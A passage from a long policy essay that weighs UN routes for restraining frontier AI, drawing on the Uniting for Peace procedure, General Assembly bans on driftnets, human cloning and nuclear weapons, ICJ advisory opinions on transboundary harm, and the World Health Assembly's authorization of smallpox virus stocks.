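People endangered by a training run that the Council had permitted might use *Kadi* to argue that their rights were at stake, but they do not yet have a reliable way to stop the run. If a court can protect one man's bank account from a Council measure, they might ask it to protect their lives too. The European Court of Human Rights helped them somewhat in *Al-Jedda* (2011) by presuming that the Council does not intend to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly. But Kadi could point to his own frozen account, whereas a resident of Athens could show only a small and disputed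 chance of dying along with everyone else. European judges also have no authority over laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

### Two ways round a veto

In November 1950, after Soviet vetoes over the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. If a veto keeps the Council from acting on a threat to the peace, the Assembly can meet in an emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including armed force if the peace has already been broken. Nine Council members can call the session, and the decision is procedural, so no veto applies. In February 2022 the Council called such a session over Russia's objection. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

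The procedure had more success in the Suez crisis of 1956, after Britain and France had vetoed calls for a ceasefire. The Assembly demanded one and sent the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. The two countries withdrew, largely because the United States put financial pressure on Britain. The Assembly's recommendation worked because a stronger state backed it, and that backing would be hard to find if the state to be restrained were the United States.

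For AI, an emergency session could recommend all of the invented draft, and even an embargo on chips, but could not oblige anyone to follow it. The recommendation would also need two thirds of the votes, which would be hard to get in an Assembly whose Second Committee had just divided 79 to 57 over a much milder text. An embargo might also conflict with trade law. WTO rules make an exception for a state carrying out its obligations under the Charter to keep the peace, but a recommendation creates no such obligations, so states would have to rely on a separate exception for their own essential security.

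The other way around a veto is newer and requires only a debate. Since April 2022, the Assembly's president has had to call one within ten working days of any veto, under a rule that Liechtenstein proposed and the Assembly adopted without a vote. After Russia's veto on space weapons, for example, UN Geneva (2024) reported that the Assembly met the following month to discuss it. Other governments raised objections there, but the veto stood.

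A debate like that after a veto on AI would at least make the vetoing government explain itself to the states it had left exposed, which would partly meet Buchanan and Keohane's demand for public reasons. But the rule applies only after a permanent member casts a veto. Germany's 2020 climate draft never reached a vote, so even if the rule had existed then, no government would have had to explain itself.

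## Three bans voted by the General Assembly: driftnets, human cloning and nuclear weapons

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority can always urge the world to stop doing something. The Assembly did so for driftnet fishing in 1991 and human cloning in 2005, and it has been doing so for nuclear weapons since 1961. Most driftnet fleets stopped, but Britain continued to clone embryos and the states with nuclear weapons kept them.

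| Target | Text | Vote | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large driftnets on the high seas | Resolution 46/215, December 1991 | None taken | The Asian fleets stopped; some others continued |
| Human cloning | Declaration, March 2005 | 84 to 34, 37 abstaining | Opponents kept their laws |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Resolution 1653, November 1961 | 55 to 20, 26 abstaining | Arsenals grew |
| Nuclear weapons altogether | Treaty, July 2017 | 122 to 1, 1 abstaining | No nuclear-armed state joined |

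### Driftnets

A driftnet hangs from floats like a curtain and drifts with the current, tangling whatever swims into it. In the late 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan caught squid in the North Pacific with nets up to 30 miles long. According to the Bangor Daily News, American, Canadian and Japanese researchers who studied such vessels in the second half of 1989 found that the nets had also caught 58,100 blue sharks, 9,173 seabirds and 914 dolphins.

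In December 1989, the Assembly first called for a moratorium on driftnet fishing, to start on 30 June 1992 unless the fishing states could agree on measures to prevent unacceptable damage. In October 1991, the Second Committee received two rival drafts, both reproduced in its report, the UN General Assembly's *Development and International Economic Cooperation* (1991). The United States and its co-sponsors wanted all large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas to end by the June deadline. Japan, which had the largest fleet, wanted more studies. The two governments reached a compromise on 25 November, and Japan's cabinet approved the moratorium the next day, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Environmentalists Finally Hook Japan to End the Use of Drift Net Fishing* (1991). Japan withdrew its own draft and co-sponsored the revised text.

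The Assembly adopted that text without a vote on 20 December as resolution 46/215, *Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing* (1991). In it, the Assembly "calls upon all members of the international community" to halve this kind of fishing by the end of June 1992 and stop it by the end of that year. That wording also covered Taiwan, which had no seat at the UN. The Assembly used "calls upon" again in 2024, when it asked states to stop using AI systems that pose undue risks.

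The first American draft said that scientific reviews "have concluded that this practice has major adverse impacts". Japan thought the science largely cleared its squid fleet. The negotiators changed the sentence to say that the reviews "have failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact". This change matters for any technology whose dangers are uncertain. Governments that could not agree that driftnets did great harm could still agree that nobody had shown them to be safe, and they accepted this as sufficient reason for a moratorium.

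The Asian fleets obeyed the driftnet ban. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) knew of no Asian vessel using large driftnets in the 1995–96 season and credited this to government programs for taking the boats out of service, according to the United Nations' *Law of the Sea* (1996). Italy still had about 650 driftnet vessels, whose owners said they could not make a living with nets shorter than 9 kilometers. In the North Pacific, patrols recorded 98 sightings of driftnet vessels in 2006 but only two in 2016, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016). The agency was not sure whether 2006 had more illegal fishing or just better patrols.

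Much of the pressure to end driftnet fishing came from American trade threats. In August 1991, the US Commerce Secretary certified that South Korea and Taiwan had violated agreements on monitoring their fleets, which allowed President George H.W. Bush to ban imports of their fish. By October, South Korea had recalled the offending boats and punished the masters and owners of 14 of them, and Taiwan had repeated its promise to end driftnet fishing by June 1992. Bush put off sanctions for 90 days, according to his message to Congress in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991).

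Congress made the threat nearly automatic in November 1992. Once the US government identifies a country whose vessels use large driftnets on the high seas, it must close US ports to those vessels and start talks with the country. If the talks fail within 90 days, the president must ban imports of the country's fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment. The United States identified Italy in March 1996, and Italy avoided sanctions by agreeing to end the fishing. Until 2015, Italian exporters still had to document how certain fish were caught.

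The same threat meant little to Iran, because American sanctions already kept out most Iranian goods. In 2009 Iran reported 752 driftnet vessels working outside its own waters. The National Marine Fisheries Service reported that Pakistani boats were routinely setting nets 10 to 12 kilometers long, as far away as Madagascar. These fleets differed from the Japanese one in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it fits the view that access to the American market mattered more than the Assembly's ban.

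The resolution still helped the United States in ways that its market power did not. In September 1991, an international trade panel had found that an American ban on Mexican tuna, meant to protect dolphins, broke trade rules. A ban was easier to defend if it supported a standard to which no UN member had objected. The resolution also gave the United States and China a basis for a 1993 agreement under which Chinese officers travel on American patrol ships. By 2016 their cooperation had led to action against driftnet vessels in 18 cases.

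### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning aims to produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Research cloning creates an embryo in the same way, but scientists destroy it within days by removing its stem cells. Governments generally supported a treaty against reproductive cloning, which France and Germany had proposed in 2001, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. But the United States, Costa Rica and others would not ban only reproductive cloning, since that might imply that research cloning was acceptable, and Britain, Belgium and others opposed any treaty that also banned research cloning.

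In November 2003, the Assembly's Legal Committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate for two years, as Iran had proposed on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The Assembly later shortened the delay, but states settled for a declaration instead of a treaty. The committee approved it by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). On 8 March 2005, the full Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 states absent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*. The supporters were 71% of the states that voted yes or no, but only 44% of the UN's 191 members at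 the time.

In the declaration, the Assembly asks states to ban human cloning in every form "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. If "inasmuch as" means "because", the ban covers all cloning. If it means "to the extent that", the ban covers only cloning that conflicts with human dignity, and each government can decide which cloning does. So a government could permit research cloning and still say it was following the declaration.

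Britain voted against the cloning declaration and said that stem-cell research would remain legal, the Times Higher Education reported. Ten weeks later, scientists at Newcastle University, working under a British government license, announced that they had cloned a human embryo. The United States had led the campaign for a total ban, but Congress never passed a federal law against cloning. In 2013, scientists in Oregon became the first to obtain stem cells from a cloned human embryo.

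*UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human*, by C-Fam, which campaigned for the ban, quoted a delegate who saw "undeniable moral and political authority" in the declaration. It added that at least six absent states had asked to be counted as supporters, bringing the total to 90. Even 90 was less than half the membership. Opponents thought a text adopted by such a divided vote lacked political weight, according to CORDIS's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents*, and what states did afterwards suggests they were right.

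Nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby, but the declaration did little to prevent it. Britain, for example, had already made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001. Cloned animals also often die young or have severe defects, which would deter most doctors and parents even where cloning was legal.

### Nuclear weapons

After the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed in the 1940s, the Assembly turned to condemning the weapons themselves. On 24 November 1961 it adopted resolution 1653, the *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons* (1961), by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The resolution declared that using nuclear weapons violated the Charter and was "a crime against mankind and civilization". The draft had passed in committee by 60 to 16, according to the record of the Assembly's *1063rd Plenary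 Meeting* (1961).

Of the four states that had nuclear weapons at the time, the United States, Britain and France voted against the declaration. The Soviet Union voted for it, 25 days after testing the largest bomb ever exploded. The vote did not bind the Soviet Union to anything, and the world's stock of warheads rose from roughly 25,000 in 1961 to about 70,000 in 1986. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Assembly condemned their use, but none had done so in the previous sixteen years either, and fear of retaliation is at least as good an explanation for both periods.

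The Assembly repeated its condemnation many times and eventually sought a treaty. In December 2016 it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference to negotiate a binding ban. No nuclear-armed state attended. On 7 July 2017, the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. States that join promise never to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states had joined by the end of 2025, none of them nuclear-armed.

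The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they would never join the treaty and that it made "no change in the legal obligations on our countries". They were right about the law, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The Assembly has no power to impose such obligations on absent states, so it could not give the conference that power. The three governments also argued that a ban does nothing about the threats that lead states to rely on nuclear weapons.

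Supporters of the treaty can reply that a treaty rule may become customary law, which binds states generally. Custom grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. In 1969, the International Court of Justice said that this practice must include the states whose interests are "specially affected". Nuclear-armed states think this means them. But Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked the sunlight. On that estimate, countries without nuclear weapons are specially affected too. Even so, a state that objects to a new custom from the start is usually exempt from it, and the nuclear-armed states have objected throughout.

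Supporters also point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the five permanent members of the Security Council promised to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. This argument is stronger because those states did accept the treaty. Their promise entitles the other parties to complain that the five have broken it, but not to set the terms of disarmament without them.

The moral case for banning nuclear weapons doesn't depend on the treaty. If exposing billions of bystanders to famine is wrong, it was wrong before anybody voted. The 122 votes add evidence of how many governments think it is wrong.

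### When a recommended ban holds

Three cases are too few to prove much, but their differences help explain why only one of the bans had much effect.

Most of the governments that would have to change their behavior had accepted the driftnet ban before it passed. Japan sponsored the final text, and Taiwan had already promised to stop. But Britain voted against the cloning declaration, and the nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. On AI, the United States has voted against even a scientific panel. China has been more willing to work through the UN, but it has not offered to stop developing frontier systems.

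A country that kept using driftnets could also lose fish sales to the United States, which was a large customer and had no big driftnet fleet of its own to protect. But the United States hosts the leading frontier AI companies and would be the main target of a ban on frontier AI. Other states could refuse to buy American AI services, but this would hurt them too. Trade pressure is also less reliable against a large economy. In its *Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch* (2026), NOAA Fisheries found that China had corrected the illegal fishing that the agency identified in 2021 but not what it identified in 2023.

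Giving up driftnets was cheap. South Korea and Taiwan had about 150 vessels each, and Italy considered a plan to buy out its whole driftnet fleet for 100 billion lire, roughly $65 million at the time. Governments could pay for that out of an ordinary fisheries budget, and boats with other gear could still catch the squid. No government could compensate the owners of frontier AI companies so easily, and several governments expect AI to decide which of them is the strongest military power, which makes AI much more like nuclear weapons than driftnets.

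Violations of an AI ban would be harder to detect than driftnet fishing but easier to detect than human cloning. Patrol aircraft can spot a ship with miles of net behind it, but nobody can see from the air whether a laboratory is cloning embryos. The largest data centers are easy to find, but an inspector would need access to the computers, or to records from them, to know what a company is training there. Detection gets harder once training is over, since a finished model fits on a few disks.

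It also helped that driftnet fishing took place on the high seas, where no state could call it a domestic matter. AI companies work inside their own countries. Their systems can do damage abroad, but a government will resist an order about what happens in its own territory more than one about the high seas.

The Assembly can meet the last condition by itself. The driftnet resolution named an activity, a halfway target and a final date. The AI resolution of March 2024 refers to "undue risks" and sets no date. A resolution that named a threshold of computing power and a date for stopping training above it would at least let everyone see who was ignoring it. The Assembly could also handle scientific disagreement as the driftnet negotiators did, by recommending a pause until developers have shown that systems trained above the threshold are safe, without claiming to know how dangerous they are.

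Frontier AI currently fails most of these tests, so a recommended ban on it would probably fare more like resolution 1653 than like the driftnet moratorium. A narrower ban might do better. States came close to a treaty banning reproductive cloning but failed to agree on one because some insisted on banning cloning for research as well. If governments ever agree that nobody should release an AI system that can copy itself onto other people's computers, they could ban such releases without first settling whether anyone may build superintelligence.

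American policy matters more than any other condition. The United States wrote the first draft of the driftnet ban, backed it with trade sanctions and ran many of the patrols. If a future administration wanted a limit on AI as much as the first Bush administration wanted one on driftnets, China would still have to agree, but several of the other obstacles would shrink at once.

### The nuclear opinion of 1996

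Resolutions that governments ignore may still help to change the law. The best guide to how much they can help is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly requested the opinion in December 1994. The idea of asking the Court came from the World Court Project, a campaign led by groups of lawyers, doctors and peace activists, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

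The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that the judges voted thirteen to one to answer the question. They found unanimously that no rule specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no comprehensive and universal rule forbids it. The findings are compatible because, in line with the Lotus principle, a weapon is not unlawful just because no rule authorizes it.

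The judges split seven to seven on the hardest point, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

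In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice also considered whether resolution 1653 and its many successors had already made nuclear weapons illegal. The Court wrote that Assembly resolutions, "even if they are not binding, may sometimes have normative value". A resolution can be evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief among states that the law requires something, and a series of resolutions can show that belief developing. Whether a resolution provides such evidence depends on its content and how the Assembly adopted it.

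The nuclear resolutions failed this test. The Court called them "a clear sign of deep concern", but many states had voted against them or abstained, and several governments still relied on nuclear deterrence. By the same reasoning, the cloning declaration, with 34 votes against, is poor evidence of a legal rule. No state opposed the AI resolutions of 2024, but in them the Assembly mostly "encouraged" states to act, which hardly suggests that states believed the law already required them to. To build up a customary rule on AI, the Assembly would need firmer wording and the support of nearly every state, including those that host the developers.

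### The duty to prevent harm abroad

A state may already have duties about frontier AI that don't depend on any resolution. In the 1930s, fumes from a Canadian company's smelter in British Columbia damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible, on the principle that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. The smelter was private, but Canada had the power to control it. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court recognized that states have a general duty to make sure activities under their control respect the environment of other states.

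The Court said much more about this duty in its opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025, which the American Society of International Law counted as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly 80 years. The Assembly had asked what obligations states have to protect the climate. The Court confirmed several, including the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). The judges applied this duty to climate change, rejecting some governments' argument that it covers a smelter's fumes but not a global problem with millions of sources. Because the duty is customary, it also applies to a state that has left a climate treaty.

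The duty requires *due diligence*, or a serious effort. A government has done its duty if it regulates carefully, even if an accident happens, and may be at fault before any harm occurs if it does nothing. How much effort is enough depends on the gravity of the risk, the scientific evidence about it and the state's abilities. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) noted that due diligence can include regulating private companies.

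A government that lets a company on its soil train an AI system that could kill people abroad looks a good deal like Canada with its smelter, and the United States and China are more capable of regulating such companies than anyone else. But the climate opinion is about the environment, so it is hard to apply directly to AI harms that involve no pollution, such as an agent breaking into a foreign government's website.

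In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. It said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. That principle isn't limited to the environment. It applies only when a state knows of the danger, but governments can hardly claim to be unaware of frontier AI risk now that the UN's scientific panel has published its report.

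In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished draft articles that are closer still to the problem of catastrophic AI. They cover activities that carry "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and such an activity would need advance authorization from the state where it takes place. Applied to frontier AI, that would mean a national licensing system. However, the articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, which would include a pandemic but perhaps not a stolen database. States have also never turned them into a treaty.

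### A question about frontier AI

Under Article 96 of the Charter, the Assembly may ask the Court for an opinion on any legal question. The Assembly voted to send the nuclear question to the Court by 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, so fewer than two thirds of those voting yes or no supported the request. A request about AI could therefore succeed even in an Assembly as divided as the one that considered the Russian draft in November 2026.

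The wording of the Assembly's question would matter a great deal. In 1994 the Assembly asked whether something was permitted, and the judges found no rule that specifically authorized it and no general rule that prohibited it. In 2023 it asked what obligations states had, and the judges listed them. If the Assembly asked whether anyone may build superintelligence, the judges might well find no rule against it, and developers could then cite that finding as permission. The Assembly would do better to ask what a state must do before and after a company on its territory trains an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm in other countries.

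The judges could answer several parts of that question, such as whether the duty to prevent harm covers damage done through software. They could say whether a host government must assess a system before its company trains it or can wait until release, whether the government must warn other states of an accident, and whether it may delay regulation because scientists disagree about the danger. They could also say whether any state may complain of a breach or only one that has been harmed. Clear answers would help national courts and make it harder for a government to claim that frontier AI is purely its own affair.

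But the Court would have to say how careful a government should be without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. In the climate case, it could rely on decades of IPCC reports, whereas the UN's AI panel has found no reliable estimate of the chance of extinction. Judges might reasonably answer that a government should be very careful because the possible harm is so great, but they would struggle to turn that into a limit on any particular model.

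The judges also could not decide what level of risk people should accept. Due diligence concerns how hard a government must try to prevent harm. A government could make that effort, license a training run and still leave the rest of the world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Whether that risk is tolerable is a moral question, and fifteen judges have no more right than forty scientists to answer it for everyone.

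An advisory opinion is not binding, and it is hard to follow one up with a lawsuit. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued Britain, India and Pakistan for failing to negotiate on disarmament, as the 1996 opinion said they must. The Court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether they had failed to do so. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president cast the deciding vote. The Court could not hear claims against the other nuclear-armed states without their consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s and China has none in force, so a state would usually need the consent of either country to sue it over AI.

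Governments may also reject what the judges say. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) reports that the Assembly adopted a resolution in May 2026 to follow up on the climate opinion, and that one delegate called the Court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty. Several governments would probably make the same objection to an opinion on AI.

A weak advisory opinion could do more harm than none. Before the climate opinion, the Center for Progressive Reform's *The General Assembly's Request for an Advisory Opinion from the ICJ* warned that the judges might find only a duty to cooperate in negotiations. The lawyer Philippe Sands had called a similar conclusion in the nuclear case "pretty catastrophic". For AI, such an opinion would let the host governments cite the yearly Global Dialogue as proof that they were complying with the law.

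The climate opinion came almost 28 months after it was requested. At the pace that the UN's panel reported, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle would double four to seven times in that period. The Assembly could ask the judges to hurry, as it has in other cases, but it would still need to phrase the question so that the answer did not depend on what AI systems could do in any one year.

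## Smallpox virus: how a UN agency has authorized a global risk

The General Assembly asked states to stop something in the cases of driftnets, cloning and nuclear weapons, but the World Health Assembly has allowed two states to keep smallpox virus, which could start a pandemic if it escaped. In 1999 it "decided to authorize" the United States and Russia to keep the last known stocks for a few more years, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (1999).

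The Assembly governs the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Each member state has one vote, and none has a veto. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, put its 20th-century death toll at 300 million.

### From 74 laboratories to two

*The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker 2009) traces the problem to a 1975 survey in which 74 laboratories reported having the virus. In 1978 a laboratory accident in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one. Two years later, when WHO confirmed that its vaccination campaign had eradicated smallpox, the Assembly urged every country to destroy its samples or send them to one of four approved centers. By 1983 only two centers were left, in Atlanta and Moscow. WHO had no power to check whether anyone had kept a vial, so it relied on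 what governments told it.

WHO's experts then recommended destroying the remaining stocks too. They proposed the end of 1993 and later June 1995, but both dates went by after scientists and some governments objected. In 1996 the Assembly recommended destruction on 30 June 1999, subject to a further Assembly decision. At that point the United States wanted to destroy the virus sooner but gave way to countries that wanted more research, according to The Independent's *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'*.

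In April 1999, a month before the Assembly met, President Clinton reversed the US position and decided to keep the American samples. Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet weapons program, had told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced tons of smallpox virus as a weapon, and American officials increasingly feared that Russia and other states had hidden stocks.

Most governments that had expressed a view still wanted to destroy the virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) reports that 79 of its 191 members answered a 1998 survey, and that 74 of them favored destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided. Five members of WHO's expert committee wanted to destroy the virus in June 1999, two wanted to destroy it eventually and two wanted to keep it. WHO's staff had drafted a resolution to start the destruction on time.

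### "Decides to authorize"

The Assembly instead authorized the two laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, a decision Tucker attributed to American pressure. The United States had wanted an open-ended research program, but India insisted on an amendment to stop work with the live virus at the end of 2002 unless the Assembly extended it. The Assembly adopted the amended text by acclamation.

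In May 2002, after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the World Health Assembly extended the permission without an end date. In *Smallpox eradication* (2002), it "decides to authorize the further, temporary, retention" of the stocks. The members would propose a new destruction date when the research results "allow consensus to be reached".

| Year | What the Assembly did | Date for destruction |
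|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Urged states to destroy their stocks or hand them over | None |
| 1996 | Recommended destruction, subject to a further decision | 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | "Decided to authorize temporary retention" | To follow by 2002 |
| 2002 | "Decides to authorize the further, temporary, retention" | When members reach consensus |
| 2007 | "Strongly reaffirms" that states should destroy the stocks | None |
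| 2011 | Reaffirmed this again | None |

Since the change in 2002, the permission has continued if the Assembly does nothing, whereas under India's amendment it would have ended. A new date needs consensus, so either holder can prevent one. The Assembly could still set a date by majority vote, since one Assembly can't bind the next, but it has never done so. The two holders have therefore had something close to a veto, although the Assembly's rules don't give them one.

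Other states have tried to restore a deadline. In 2006 Namibia, speaking for 46 African countries, proposed destroying the stocks by June 2010, but the United States would agree only to a "major review" of the research, according to CIDRAP, an American center that reports on infectious disease. In 2011 the United States and Russia backed a plan to wait five years before setting a date, and The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* reported that Iran led the opposition. The Assembly settled on a three-year delay.

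WHO has described the Assembly's most recent discussion, in May 2024, in two different ways. On its page about the *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* (variola virus is the scientific term for smallpox virus), WHO states that the Assembly "endorsed the continuing retention" of the virus and will review the matter by 2029. In a 2025 progress report, WHO wrote only that member states "noted" the benefits of the research and that it should continue. The first wording comes close to permission, while the second describes only part of a discussion. Either way, the permission still stands because the 2002 authorization never expired.

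### The conditions

The Assembly named the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and Vector, a state laboratory in Siberia, as the two places that may keep the live virus. Under the 1999 resolution, their research on it must be open and may go ahead only "with the agreement and under the control of WHO".

The advisory committee, whose members come from every WHO region, reviews the research. According to WHO, the committee concluded at its first meeting, in December 1999, that the work should "under no circumstances" continue beyond 2002. It is still reviewing proposals. WHO's *Eradication de la variole* (2008) reported that the committee's scientific subcommittee had approved 12 proposals and rejected 12 by late 2007. African governments complained in 2006 that the committee did not represent the world broadly enough.

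WHO is supposed to inspect each site every two years. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that the COVID-19 pandemic only partly explains. Inspectors inspected Vector again in November 2025. They visited Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO (2026)).

The Atlanta inspection went ahead even though the United States was no longer a member of WHO. The government had announced in January that it had completed its withdrawal, citing WHO's handling of the pandemic among other reasons (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). A group of senators warned in a letter published by Senator Kaine's office that leaving would increase the danger from the smallpox stocks. The American government has so far kept letting the inspectors in, but it could stop, and WHO could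 not force it to resume.

### For and against keeping the virus

The case for keeping the virus starts from the possibility that someone else may have it. If so, destroying the two known stocks would not remove the danger, and scientists would lose their best means of testing drugs and vaccines against the real virus. Grant reported in *Researchers* that scientists led by Inger Damon of the CDC argued on research grounds for delaying destruction. The CDC holds one of the two stocks, which gives Damon an interest in the outcome but doesn't make her wrong.

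The fear of undeclared virus is reasonable. In June 2014, workers at an American government site in Maryland found 16 old vials that were labeled as smallpox or might have contained it. Six held live virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Other governments could also lose track of smallpox for decades, as the United States did.

Opponents reply that the known stocks are themselves dangerous, because a laboratory accident could release the virus or an employee could steal it. Tucker noted that the FBI blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a scientist at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory. *Should the US and Russia destroy their stocks of smallpox virus?* (Hammond, 2007) called destruction "overdue". Destroying the stocks would also let governments treat anyone who later kept or used the virus as a criminal, which is awkward while two governments officially keep it.

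Each side can find support in WHO's reviews. According to Asher, a review WHO commissioned in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. In 2018, most members of the advisory committee thought that scientists no longer needed live virus to develop safer vaccines but still needed it to develop more antiviral drugs. The committee was split over whether they needed it for diagnostic tests.

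### The horsepox experiment

In 2016 the advisory committee learned that David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had made horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from scratch. They had ordered pieces of its DNA from a commercial supplier, joined them together and used a helper virus to turn the result into live virus. They published the work, which cost about $100,000, in January 2018. The horsepox genome is slightly longer than that of smallpox, so genome length was no obstacle to making smallpox in the same way.

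Under WHO's recommendations, nobody may try to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and no laboratory except the two repositories may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. But these rules apply to a laboratory only if its government writes them into national law or biosafety guidelines.

*Smallpox eradication*, a briefing from the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists who favor destroying the virus, called it ironic that destruction in 1996 would have prevented this danger, because nobody had sequenced the virus by then. This seems mistaken, since scientists published complete sequences in the early 1990s and WHO's experts had made sequencing a condition of destruction. The sequences would have remained in the scientific literature after the samples were destroyed.

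The experiment weakened the main arguments both for destroying the stocks and for keeping them. Destroying them would no longer make the virus unobtainable, but it would also be a smaller loss to research, because a government that urgently needed the virus could probably make it again. The advisory committee concluded instead that countries should be ready for smallpox to return.

### Permission, or a record of what the holders wanted

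The Assembly's resolutions had little legal force. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt regulations on a few subjects, including the international spread of disease, and these bind every member that does not opt out in time. But the smallpox resolutions are not regulations. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research on dangerous viruses for protective and other peaceful purposes, so the two holders were not breaking it merely by keeping smallpox for medical research. When the Assembly "authorized" them to keep the virus, it mainly lifted its own recommendation that they destroy it.

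The holders' legal position would be weaker if some of the virus belonged to other countries. Supporters of destruction argue that the United States and Russia hold the collections in trust for everyone. In 2007 the Assembly asked who owned them, and WHO wrote to the ten states that had declared stocks in 1977. Seven had replied by April 2008. One said it still owned the samples it had sent, while others had given up their rights or never mentioned them. WHO concluded that ownership was uncertain and varied from one collection to another. A government that stores another country's virus may well need permission to keep it, but that permission would have to come from the owner.

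In practice, the countries holding the virus usually got what they wanted. Russia moved its whole collection from Moscow to Siberia in 1994 without asking WHO first. Clinton decided to keep the US stock before the Assembly made its decision in 1999. The United States would almost certainly have kept the stock even if the Assembly had called for its destruction, so on the main question the Assembly largely recorded the US decision.

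The Assembly had more influence on the terms. The holders accepted outside review of their experiments, regular inspections and a duty to publish results. They would not have needed to accept any of these if they had kept the virus as their own property. The arrangement has also affected other countries. South Africa destroyed its last fragments of smallpox DNA in January 2014 in front of WHO witnesses. Like the driftnet fleets, most of the laboratories that gave up smallpox lost little, but they might have been less willing if the two remaining holders had refused any supervision.

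The authorization was real but limited. WHO's approval determines whether an experiment follows the rules. But the Assembly never had the power to decide whether the virus would exist, and its permission to keep the virus would have meant more if it could have refused.

### Whether authorizing needs more legitimacy than forbidding

If the virus escaped from the laboratory in Atlanta or the one in Siberia, it could kill people in Lagos or Lima who never agreed to the research. They would have less protection than people near the Atlanta laboratory. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination decades ago, and WHO estimated in 2019 that the world had 600 to 700 million doses in stock, enough for fewer than one person in ten. WHO itself held 2.8 million doses, and its members had pledged 27 million more. The United States says it has enough for every American.

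If WHO permits research on smallpox virus and the virus escapes, WHO has helped expose people to a danger they would not otherwise have faced. If it forbids the research and a terrorist releases a hidden sample, the terrorist is mainly to blame. This difference in responsibility is the main reason for asking more of a body that permits a risk than of one that forbids it.

A ban could also harm people who never agreed to it. If destroying the virus meant that nobody developed a drug, some people might die in an attack they would otherwise have survived. WHO's purpose is to protect health, so it can't treat those deaths as somebody else's responsibility. The research program's best-known product is tecovirimat, which in 2018 became the first drug approved for smallpox.

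It is hard to say how much would have been lost under a ban. The American regulator based its approval of tecovirimat on tests in animals infected with related viruses, so the drug might have been developed without the smallpox stocks. Nobody has needed it for smallpox. Doctors have given it to patients with mpox, a milder related disease, but two trials found in 2024 that it healed sores no faster than a placebo.

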